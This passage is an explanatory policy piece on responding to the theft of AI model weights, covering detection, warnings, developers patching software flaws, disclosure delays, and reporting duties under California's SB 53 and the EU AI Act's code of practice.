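| Trace the copy | Logs can identify the account | Requires the stolen file or a way to send it prompts |
| Ask websites to remove copies | Not needed | Slows a public leak, but does nothing about a secret copy |
| Find and fix flaws that the model could exploit | Useful | Probably the best remaining defence |

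A warning is more useful if it explains what the stolen model can do. A bank can prepare for a model that is good at breaking into a particular kind of software, but it can do little if it learns only that someone has stolen an AI model. Governments can look for signs that nobody else can see, such as a foreign agency suddenly gathering chips and engineers. Cloud companies could check whether any customer has begun running a very large model of unknown origin, though this would be hard with customers who encrypt their work.

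The developer can use its own copy of the stolen model to look for flaws in widely used software. It probably has more chips than the thief and certainly knows the model better, but the thief needs only one flaw that the developer missed or that a victim has not fixed. Giving defenders early access to a newer model would also help, provided the developer has closed the route the thief used, since otherwise it might lose that model too.

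Developers have reasons to keep quiet about a theft, since an announcement can alarm customers and investors and may alert the thief to the investigation. A short delay can be justified while police or intelligence officers track the intruder. But months of silence take away time that everyone else needs to prepare, which is the main argument for compulsory reporting.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, but a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. A company that promises only to prevent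 theft by criminals therefore has no duty under this law to prevent theft by a government.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency used a stolen model for espionage, the developer might never have to report the theft under this provision. If the theft did lead to someone being hurt, the report would come too late to prevent that injury.

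The European Union's rules are stricter about theft. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of a model's weights, within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been hurt.

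Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act but can show their compliance in other ways. The code leaves signatories considerable room for interpretation. For example, Anthropic says it guards against unsophisticated insiders, and regulators would have to decide whether that is enough. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on the code and SB 53 to show what a compliant policy might look like, but METR warned that the example might not fully comply.

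The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones on general tests in about three months, so a developer might argue that its duty under the code to guard a model ends soon after release. For hacking, the lag has been closer to six months. A regulator that looked only at general tests could lift the duty while the model was still unusually useful to a thief.
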